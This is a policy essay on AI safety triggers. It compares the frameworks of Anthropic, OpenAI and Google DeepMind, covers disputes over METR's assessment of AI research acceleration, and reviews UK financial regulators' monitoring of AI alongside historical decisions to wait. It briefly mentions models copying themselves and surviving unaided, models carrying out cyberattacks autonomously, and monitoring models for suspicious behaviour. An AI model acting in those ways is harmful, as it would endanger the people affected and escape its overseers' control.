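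Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. Capability levels turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, and a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to act. Some of the protections it had in mind for later levels may be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. And if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances. Anthropic says in the policy that this last situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

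Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because the declaration would have been so burdensome.

Anthropic had also hoped that when models reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments to require safeguards from all developers. Other companies adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the EU have since required developers to publish theirs. But Anthropic found little progress at the federal level. This is unsurprising, because a company's threshold can oblige the company to act, but no federal agency had promised to act when models reached it.

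### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI's original 2023 framework allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version uses two levels, High and Critical. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

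That version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. At least on paper, this exception is narrower than Anthropic's, because OpenAI must confirm what the competitor did before relaxing its safeguards, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence.

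GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026, and the company released it. The trigger held only if the safeguards met a standard that OpenAI had fixed for that level beforehand.

Google DeepMind has been the least specific about responses. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Google's 2024 framework listed dangerous capability levels and possible protections but left the company to match them case by case. Later versions recommend a security level for each capability. Since February 2025, Google has described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they do little for society unless other developers adopt them too. Its September 2025 version requires a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level. Google separated its own promises from its advice to the industry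 a year before Anthropic did, and all three companies now make some safeguards depend on what rivals do.

### A threshold met by expectation

The first hard test of version 3 came from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. "Doubled" means that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the old rate. Gains in effective compute multiply, so if a normal year brings a ninefold increase, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold increase.

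It has been hard to tell when that happens. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR then saw the unredacted report, and Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.

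In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. In a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, a METR employee who had not seen the unredacted material, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Cotra based this conclusion on a second METR study, published the same day as the review.

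That study's central estimate was a doubling, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's definition also applies different standards of proof to the doubling and its cause. Automation need only "plausibly" be the cause, but the company must "observe or expect" the doubling, and the policy does not state how confident it has to be.

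On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a share filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, the company had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the whole research programme.

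Acting on a forecast is good trigger design because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred. A threshold that fires while the risk is still low also leaves some margin. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

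Anthropic's planned response is also less drastic than the threshold might suggest. The company plans to record all its critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or models, pursue ambitious security research, check Claude's behaviour more systematically and publish further reports. These measures are useful, but none of them requires the company to slow down. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". It is unclear which duties have begun, since the requirement for outside review applies to models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it, but Zinner points out that the company dropped from the filing an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

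### Did the companies move the line?

Critics accuse companies of rewriting their triggers when they are about to reach them. Anthropic's changelog is the best place to check this, because the company records its revisions there and usually explains them.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more testing, and no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability did not justify those safeguards |
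| October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent tests crowded out better ones |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger comes from large numbers of users |
| February 2026 | The general promise to pause becomes a promise to delay in two situations | One company's pause may not make the world safer |
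| July 2026 | The AI research threshold counts only a rise in the overall pace of progress | The threshold should capture self-improvement that feeds on itself |

All of these changes made the policy less demanding, and the timing sometimes looks bad. The exception for insiders took effect eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The July revision specified that a large AI speedup of research would not count as crossing the line if other factors slowed research enough to keep the overall pace level. In METR's view, Anthropic's models may have been crossing the line at about the time of this revision.

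The table leaves out changes that made Anthropic's commitments stricter. Anthropic added the AI research threshold itself in 2024 and another threshold, covering AI help for states' weapons programmes, in 2025. In 2026 it gave an independent trust the power to demand outside reviews. The AI research threshold was still triggered in November, despite the July revision.

Anthropic's defence is that its early triggers were badly specified. That is convincing for the self-replication threshold, which it chose partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many early tests and protections could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Bad specification explains less well why a run of corrections mostly favours the company making them, since honest mistakes should sometimes have made the triggers too lenient.

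The argument that some responses cannot work unilaterally is sound for security against hostile states, which may be more than any company can provide. It is also fairly strong for a long pause, if competitors would use the time to overtake the company that paused. It doesn't explain the exception for insiders, because Anthropic could have planned for insiders on its own.

On this record, companies have been reasonably honest about when a trigger has fired. They acted without proof in 2025, and Anthropic did not wait for proof in November 2026. They have been much less reliable about what happens next, and the promise to stop was not kept. The Carnegie Endowment primer had warned that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation would eventually have to replace those commitments.

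A ministry lobbied by an industry and facing an election would have similar temptations. It could protect a trigger by having one body respond to it and a different body decide whether to revise it. It could also keep reporting results under the old definition for a year after any change. If Anthropic had done this in July, readers could have seen both the overall pace of progress and how much slower it would have been without AI, and judged whether the new definition had changed the result.

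## Monitoring while waiting

An indicator can trigger intervention only if somebody measures it. Governments that decide to wait usually say they are monitoring the risk, which can mean anything from testing every new model to following the news. A promise to monitor justifies waiting only if the monitoring could reveal the danger in time to act.

### What officials need to see

Suppose a financial regulator is worried about herding, in which many AI trading agents sell at once and turn a bad day on the markets into a crash. It decides not to restrict the agents yet. To find out in time if that was a mistake, it needs access to the agents so that specialists can run many of them together in a simulated market, because testing one bank's agent alone would show very little about herding.

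The regulator also has to know how widely banks use the agents, because herding can happen only if many banks use them. It needs incident reports too, including near misses, such as a bank having to switch off an agent that was selling more than its instructions allowed.

Regulators have to collect this information often enough to keep up with changes in use. Suppose agents handle 2% of trades when a regulator first surveys banks, the share doubles every six months, and officials consider 10% dangerous. The share passes 10% after about 14 months. A regulator that surveys banks every three months will find out by month 15, but one that surveys them every two years won't find out until month 24, when the share is 32%.

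Staff then have to understand the reports they receive, and officials have to act on them. Suppose banks notice four in five incidents and report four in five of those. The regulator's staff recognize the importance of four in five reports, and officials act in time on four in five of the warnings that staff pass on. The regulator then acts in time on only 41% of incidents, which is below the 62.5% detection rate that waiting had to exceed to be better than acting in the earlier example.

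A review date makes officials examine the evidence they have gathered and decide again whether to wait. They also need the legal power to act on their conclusion. If a regulator needs a new law before it can suspend an AI agent, it might spot the danger early and still be unable to do much about it.

The power to demand information matters as well, though firms sometimes cooperate without it. When the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, studied lending by private investment funds, all the major firms took part voluntarily, including many with headquarters overseas. Randall Kroszner, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary hearing that one reason was that the firms were also getting data they had never had (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). AI developers might similarly value pooled reports of attacks on their models.

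### Which measures are already law

Casper and colleagues designed their fifteen evidence-seeking measures to give governments much of this information. They recorded which measures each jurisdiction had in place in February 2025. The table shows the three jurisdictions that had made the most progress.

| Measure | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Yes | Proposed, in part | Yes |
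| Registration of frontier models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documents on intended uses and basic facts | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Developer's own risk assessment | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Independent risk assessment | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Plan to reduce risks to society | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Reports on use after release | Yes | No | No |
| Documents on security | Yes | Partly | No |
| Documents on computing power | Partly | No | No |
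| Documents on shutdown procedures | Partly | No | No |
| Access to these documents for officials and, with redactions, the public | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Comparison of developers' documents in court | No | No | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | No |

The United Kingdom, the United States and Canada each had only one item on the list in place, a government institute. A Brazilian bill would have required incident reports, but only the Senate had passed it.

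Incident reporting is now compulsory in California, under SB 53, as well as in the EU. California and New York both require developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were due to start in August 2026. Britain still has no law on frontier AI, and the American government's reviews of new models before release are voluntary.

Independent assessment and comparing developers' records in court would probably do most to keep companies honest in their other documents, but no jurisdiction had fully adopted either by February 2025. Companies have a legal motive to keep dangers out of their records, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with a 1981 case that Ford lost. If a court could compare a developer's records with those of its rivals, a developer that had skipped a standard safety test would have to explain why. This could improve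 safety practices across the industry, but it could also lead every company to copy the same mediocre paperwork, which is a good reason to have outside specialists test the models too.

Even the full list would not give a financial regulator enough information, because it mostly covers the companies that build models and includes little about the banks that use them. It also includes no review dates and no power to restrict anything. A 2026 British dispute over AI in finance was largely about these omissions.

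### The charge of "wait and see"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee scrutinises the Treasury (Britain's finance ministry) and the country's financial regulators. It cannot impose legal obligations, but it can question officials in public. On 20 January 2026, after an inquiry of nearly a year, the Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. According to *AI in financial services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW, the Committee thought the three bodies were not doing enough and were exposing the public and the financial system to harm.

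Bobby Dean, a member of the Committee, later recalled hearing from witnesses that the financial sector was perhaps under-prepared for advances in AI, while regulators said their existing frameworks were fine.

Its most concrete evidence concerned the Critical Third Parties regime, which lets the Treasury place technology suppliers under the supervision of financial regulators if many banks depend on them. More than a year after the regime began, the Treasury had not designated any companies, and the Committee said it could not see why.

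All three bodies rejected the label in replies that the Committee published in April (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). They argued that existing rules already covered AI. The FCA, for instance, pointed to its rules on how firms treat consumers and on the personal accountability of senior managers.

The Bank gave the most detailed defence. Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was being proactive and would "not hesitate to act when justified". The Bank had issued principles in 2023 on managing the risks of all kinds of models, including AI, and was about to run its fourth survey of AI use in finance with the FCA. In 2025 the two had set up the AI Consortium, in which public officials and people from industry study problems such as dependence on a few suppliers.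 Officials had also held roundtables with banks and insurers, and were working with the AI Security Institute on the risks of AI agents.

Breeden's main evidence that the Bank could wait came from its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk". The committee added that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

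This monitoring is much more than doing nothing, but some of it was poorly suited to finding danger. The survey runs every two years. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the Treasury Committee in July that a leading model lasts two or three months before a more powerful one replaces it, so eight to twelve generations could pass between surveys. The Bank can learn about some of them from its regular conversations with banks. It held three of the roundtables to learn what kept firms from adopting AI, which is useful for promoting adoption but an indirect way to look for risks. Breeden also cited the industry's approval of the Bank's flexible rules. That approval shows the rules are not too burdensome, but it is weak evidence that they are strict enough.

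The Financial Policy Committee was watching four areas: AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in financial markets, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks from outside. Breeden did not say what level of adoption, or of anything else, would lead the Bank to tighten its rules, so nobody could tell how close it was to finding action "justified".

The Bank had a good answer to the Committee's "wait and see" label if the label meant neglect. But if it meant watching closely and leaving the rules alone until the evidence got stronger, it was a reasonable description of what the Bank was doing, and the Bank would have done better to accept it and defend the wait.

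### Which recommendations the authorities accepted

| What the Committee wanted | Reply published in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specifically about AI | The Bank agreed that such tests were valuable and was adding AI scenarios to its existing ones, but did not promise a separate AI test |
| The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 | The Treasury expected to make its first decisions in 2026, but did not commit itself to designating those companies |
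| The Financial Policy Committee should monitor progress and, if necessary, formally press the Treasury to move faster | The Bank agreed to monitor progress, and did not mention pressing the Treasury |
| The FCA should publish guidance on AI by the end of 2026 | The FCA cited its 2024 explanation of how existing rules apply |

The reply on stress testing came closest to acceptance. The Bank was also working with foreign authorities on simulations of herding by trading agents, which could provide the evidence the hypothetical regulator needed.

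*TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), a summary on the law blog Regulation Tomorrow, mentions no date for new guidance. The FCA instead described a service in which firms can experiment with AI and a review of how AI will affect retail finance into the 2030s.

The Treasury's reply annoyed the Committee most. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but "perplexed at the apparent inertia" over the unused powers.

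Within three months, the Treasury designated the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and regulators began overseeing them on 13 July (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). This met much of the Committee's demand well before its deadline. But the Treasury chose these companies as providers of cloud services and other technology, and the first group did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models were by then causing the most concern.

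### How the assessment changed

Breeden signed the Bank's reply on 1 April 2026. About a week later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The Financial Policy Committee's tone was very different when it next reviewed the subject on 26 June. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), rapid progress in frontier AI had significantly increased the risk to financial stability from cyberattacks and technical failures.

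In a letter to Hillier on 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that Mythos was no longer the only model with such abilities, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also shown a step change. In tests, frontier models could now plan and carry out attacks without help. Banks often depend on the same software and suppliers, so a single flaw could affect many of them at once. Bailey also noted that the tests did not show that models could reliably defeat well-defended targets, that large-scale use was expensive, and that developers restricted access to the most powerful versions. But Bailey did not expect those limits to last, partly because open-weight models would probably catch up.

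None of this contradicts the March finding, which concerned financial firms' own use of AI. Bailey still thought in July that AI trading agents were "more talk than actuality". The danger that grew came from attackers outside the banks, and the Bank could have had perfect data on banks' use of AI and still missed it. The Financial Policy Committee had listed outside cyber threats among its four areas a year earlier, so it was monitoring the right risk, but the finding that Breeden relied on covered only part of what the committee was monitoring.

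At the hearing on 14 July, Dean suggested that critics would say "I told you so" and asked what the Bank had failed to foresee. Bailey replied that the developers had been surprised too. This is a fair response to the charge of missing something obvious, but a weaker defence of the Bank's preparations, because a body that expects surprises can plan its response before it knows when they will come. Dean then asked whether Bailey still believed that existing frameworks were enough. Bailey discussed cyberattacks and banks' own use of AI separately, but did not answer yes or no.

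The official response was fairly quick. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury jointly told firms what they should do about the new cyber risks, and in June an industry group that the Bank co-chairs issued guidance. Both steps worked within existing rules. Larger changes were still under discussion in July, such as requiring the most important systems to have a backup that could provide a basic service after an attack. The Bank also planned to focus its cyber stress tests more on attacks that hit several firms at once.

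The Bank did well to publish its assessments regularly. The Financial Policy Committee meets about every three months and releases a record, so anyone can compare the March and June records and see that its judgement had changed. A report published every two years would have revealed the change much later.

The Bank had still not set a trigger for action. The Financial Policy Committee said that the danger would depend on how fast models improved, how soon malicious users got hold of them and how well firms strengthened their defences. Bailey discussed the same factors without putting a figure on any of them. The Bank could have promised to require stand-in systems once an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview on a named test, or once attackers could exploit a newly published flaw faster than most banks could fix it. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 was roughly as good at building attacks as Mythos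 Preview had been in April. If the first trigger had been in place, banks would have known that they would next be required to have stand-in systems.

At the July hearing, Dean also asked whether the Bank could look inside the newly designated companies' "black boxes" and had the staff to hold them to account. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, said the companies were open to discussion and that the Bank's supervisory arm had divisions of specialists in operational resilience. Those specialists can presumably judge whether a cloud provider would recover from a breakdown, but judging what an AI model can do takes different skills. For that, the Bank relies on the AI Security Institute, which relies on developers' goodwill.

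### What monitoring costs

Monitoring takes up firms' time. A bank that took part in everything on Breeden's list would have filled in a survey, attended roundtables, sent people to the AI Consortium and answered its supervisors' questions. A large bank can easily manage that, but a small one might have to take its few technical staff away from fixing its software.

Regulators also have to take staff from other work. When an MP asked in July about cuts to the Bank's climate risk team, Bailey replied that the Bank had to allocate resources according to relative risk, and that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly". That may be the right choice, but it means the Bank is watching another serious risk less closely.

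Looking for flaws can also create new problems. By 22 May, Anthropic said it had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Somebody has to check each one and repair those that are real, and every repair has a small chance of breaking something. Bailey warned that the volume of repairs could cause outages across the financial system even without an attack. The flaws are still worth fixing, since attackers could find them too, but a government that pays for the search should also plan for the repairs.

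Bailey told the Committee that some information about individual banks' defences was confidential, and described the sector only as a whole. This secrecy is sensible, because a public list of weak banks would help attackers and might frighten depositors, but it means that MPs and the public have to trust the Bank's word on how well prepared banks are. Casper and colleagues suggest giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version. The Bank could also publish aggregate figures, such as how many major banks could rebuild their core systems within two days of an attack.

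The greatest danger is that studying a problem becomes a substitute for deciding what to do about it. Bommasani and colleagues ended their 2024 call for evidence-based policy with four milestones: a classification of AI risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible interventions, and a blueprint linking policy responses to conditions in society. Casper and colleagues call these easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". For example, a large database of AI risks already existed, but nobody could say whether it met the first milestone. If there is no way to tell when research is complete, officials can always ask for more. This criticism applies less to the fourth milestone, because a blueprint with specific conditions would amount to a set of triggers.

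According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the consortium's discussions and output should not be taken as an indication of future policy. This is reasonable for a group that includes firms the Bank regulates, but it means that the consortium could identify a serious risk without anyone having to respond, even if everyone acts in good faith. Before a study begins, the Bank could name the decision the study is meant to inform and the date by which officials will make that decision.

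Some questions, such as who is liable when a bank's AI agent exceeds its instructions, need a decision more than they need data. A human agent who did so would normally be liable, but an AI system is not a legal person. Bailey, who stressed that he was not a lawyer, thought the bank would probably be responsible for everything its AI agent did, and said that the law had hardly been tested. He expected such questions to need answers before banks really began to trade through AI agents. Surveys of adoption will not answer them, and if banks are waiting for answers, the surveys will keep finding little adoption.

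## Decisions to wait outside AI that were later judged

It is too early to tell whether the Bank of England was right not to change its rules on AI. Other officials decided to wait before acting on a faulty aircraft, a growing financial market and an artificial sweetener, and enough time has passed to compare their reasons with what happened.

### How to judge a wait

Harm after a wait does not prove that the wait was wrong. Suppose a regulator declines to act on ten unrelated risks, each with a 5% chance of becoming a disaster, because the available measures are justified only at 10% or more. Each decision is sound, yet the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A regulator that wrongly ignores a 50% risk will still see no disaster half the time.

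Judging a decision to wait fairly starts with what officials knew at the time and what they could have found out by asking. The next question is whether their reason for waiting followed from that evidence. It also matters whether they had said what would change their minds and kept the power to act if it happened. The outcome is still some evidence. If officials put the chance of a crash at 2% and one follows within months, they may have been unlucky, but the estimate deserves a second look.

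Selective memory also distorts the record. Imagine 100 decisions to wait, of which 10 end in disaster. If people remember nine of the disasters but only three of the other 90 waits, they will think that three-quarters of waits fail, when the true figure is a tenth. Famous cases can therefore illustrate how waits go wrong, but they are not a reliable guide to how often they do. People can also easily mistake successful early action for a false alarm, because the disaster it prevented never happened.

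### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if this happened again.

Its engineers then estimated the remaining danger. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report*, they calculated on 3 December that without a fix there could be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a life of 30 years, and that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired.

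The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Aerospace America reports that the agency thought the directive was sufficient and expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, confirmed to the committee's staff that the agency had decided the software changes could wait. He added that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them.

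Fifteen crashes over the life of the fleet would mean a much smaller risk over a few months, which may be why officials felt able to wait. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had 387 of the aircraft by March 2019, and that many would fly about 226 aircraft-years in the seven months from December to July. On this rough calculation, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%. The figure depends heavily on how many crews would fail, as the table shows.

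| Crews that fail to react properly | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Chance of at least one crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 69% |

The evidence for "1 in 100" was poor. MCAS had misfired on two known flights, both by the same aircraft. The first crew recovered, reportedly with help from an off-duty pilot, and the second crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of any failure in two attempts would be about 2%. That calculation is a little unfair, because nobody would have made it if there had been no crash. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this with the FAA, but the agency could still have tested some ordinary airline crews in a simulator before relying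 on them to handle a misfire.

Officials had a date for the software, but they do not seem to have set any condition for grounding the fleet sooner. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft in the five months after the Lion Air crash. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, bringing the total killed to 346, according to FlightGlobal.

Even then, the FAA waited three days for more data and was the last major regulator to ground the aircraft. According to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*, agency engineers had suggested there was a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Officials did not act on the estimate, which lacked detailed flight data and had not been through managerial review.

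At a hearing in December 2019, Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, asked whether the FAA should have grounded the fleet after the first crash. Steve Dickson, who had since become head of the agency, replied that it "really didn't know what the root cause" was at the time. In later written answers, Dickson said that the agency had known about the sensor and MCAS, and had already decided that the software needed a permanent change.

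The committee accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with the public's safety. Democratic staff wrote that report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. Senior Republicans were less critical, saying that the FAA had followed its certification process and had based decisions on assumptions that it now had to re-evaluate (AJOT, *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*). The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that waiting for detailed data after the second crash was the FAA's usual practice, but called the agency's processes "outdated" (CNN, 2023). The inspector general also told the FAA to document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet (HSToday).

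The decision looks wrong even leaving aside the second crash. The FAA based it on one assumption about pilots, which the little evidence available contradicted and which the agency could have tested within weeks. The agency declined to discuss the 2018 forecast when a National Academies panel reviewed its forecasting method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

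### Derivatives, 1998 to 2000

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The most common kind is a swap, in which two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on how the rate moves. Traders arrange over-the-counter derivatives privately rather than through an exchange, so outsiders can see little of the market.

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), then led by Brooksley Born, published a paper asking whether the over-the-counter derivatives market needed regulation and, if so, what kind. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected. At their request, Congress limited the CFTC's power to make rules about swaps until the end of March 1999. It did so about a month after Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed.

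In November 1999, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* made the case for leaving the market alone. The group's members were the heads of the same four bodies, although Born had left the CFTC by then. The group found "no compelling evidence of problems" with privately negotiated swaps that would justify regulating them under the main commodities law. It reasoned that the parties were sophisticated enough to protect themselves, that regulators already supervised most dealers at least indirectly, and that the contracts were hard to manipulate. Opponents of Born's proposal had also argued that regulation would drive an $80 trillion business overseas, according to American Banker's *Capital Briefs Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*. The $80 trillion is the total on which traders calculate their payments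 and is a poor guide to how much anyone could lose.

Some of these reasons were weak at the time. *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, a critique by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that Orange County in California went bankrupt in 1994 after losing $1.5 billion on derivatives. A county government with that much to invest would have counted as a sophisticated party. The argument also concerned whether the two sides to a swap could protect themselves, but the hedge fund's near-collapse had raised the question of what would happen to everyone else if one side failed.

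The four agencies may also have been less united than they appeared. The group called its recommendations unanimous, but Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve declined to endorse closer scrutiny of some dealers' unregulated affiliates and only deferred to the others. Two weeks before publication, the White House economist Williams wrote in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives* (1999) that the agencies had "resolved or smoothed over" nearly all their differences.

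On paper, this was a decision to wait. The group promised to keep monitoring the market and said regulation might become necessary if, for example, other traders came to rely on the prices set on new electronic trading systems. But it also asked Congress to write the exemption into law, and Congress broadly did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. After that, the CFTC could not have regulated most swaps without a new act of Congress, even if its monitoring had turned up a serious problem.

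The law also covered products about which there was hardly any evidence. At the end of 1998, interest rate contracts made up 72% of the market, foreign exchange contracts 26% and contracts linked to shares 2%. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, were too small to appear in that breakdown. Within ten years the market for them was huge. The insurer AIG had sold so many on mortgage-related debt that in September 2008 it could not meet its obligations, and the government had to rescue it.

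In 2011, the majority of the official inquiry into the financial crisis called the 2000 law a key turning point on the way to the crisis. All four Republican appointees dissented, blaming other causes such as housing policy or a worldwide credit bubble. They had a point, because interest rate swaps caused relatively little trouble and many closely supervised banks failed too. Nobody can be sure that the CFTC would have spotted the danger in credit default swaps. In 2010, though, Congress reversed course and required traders to report swaps and to put many of them through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and absorbs the loss if one fails to pay. The Working Group had recognised in 1999 that clearing could reduce the risk to the financial system, but had left it voluntary.

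Declining to regulate interest rate swaps in 1999 was defensible. It was much harder to defend stopping an agency that had so far only asked questions, or taking away the power to act on the answers.

### Saccharin

The saccharin case shows that a legislature can delay a ban without ignoring the evidence for one. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that had eaten very large amounts of the sweetener. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban and had little choice, because American law prohibited any food additive shown to cause cancer in animals, whatever the dose. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and many diabetics and dieters protested.

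That November, Congress suspended the ban for 18 months, ordered more research, and required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Congress waited because nobody knew whether the result in rats applied to people. The decision was also fairly easy to reverse, since the FDA could have taken saccharin off the shelves at any time if the research had found that it harmed people. Some harm might have occurred by then, but consumers who read the label could avoid it.

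The suspension had an expiry date, so Congress had to renew it or let the FDA proceed. Congress renewed it repeatedly, and a measure meant to last 18 months was still in force two decades later. Researchers eventually found that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in humans. The government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and Congress abolished the label the same year.

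Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, count the 1977 label as a genuine false alarm. Waiting on the ban was therefore right, and the label turned out to be unnecessary. Requiring the label was still reasonable at the time, and it did far less damage than a mistaken ban would have.

American regulators dealt with nitrites in a similar way. These preservatives can form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. Officials decided against a ban in the late 1970s because they had no good substitute. The Department of Agriculture instead made producers use less nitrite and add an ingredient, such as a form of vitamin C, that stops the compounds from forming. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of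 detectable levels of the compounds. Hansen and Tickner regard the response as good management of two competing risks, though critics have called the scare unfounded.

### Synthetic biology and "prudent vigilance"

In May 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that they had made a bacterial cell controlled by a genome they had assembled from chemicals. President Obama asked the national bioethics commission to report within six months on synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms or their parts.

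The commission knew that the field might one day help someone make a dangerous pathogen or release an organism that harmed the environment. But it found that researchers could do much less than the headlines suggested. The Venter team had copied a natural genome, with small changes, and put it into an existing cell. In December 2010 the commission advised against a moratorium and saw no need at that time for a new regulator. It recommended "prudent vigilance", which meant continually assessing the likely benefits and risks before and after a project begins.

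The recommendations included better coordination between agencies and a review of the rules for releasing organisms into the environment. The commission wanted much of this work done within 18 months. It did not say what discovery would justify a moratorium, and "vigilance" is vague enough to cover almost any amount of watching. Dozens of environmental and civil society groups rejected the advice and called for a halt to releases.

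No known disaster has followed, and the field has produced useful medicines and industrial chemicals. But no official inquiry has judged the decision, and not all later events have been reassuring. In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post. Many companies that sell DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, but American law still did not require all of them to.

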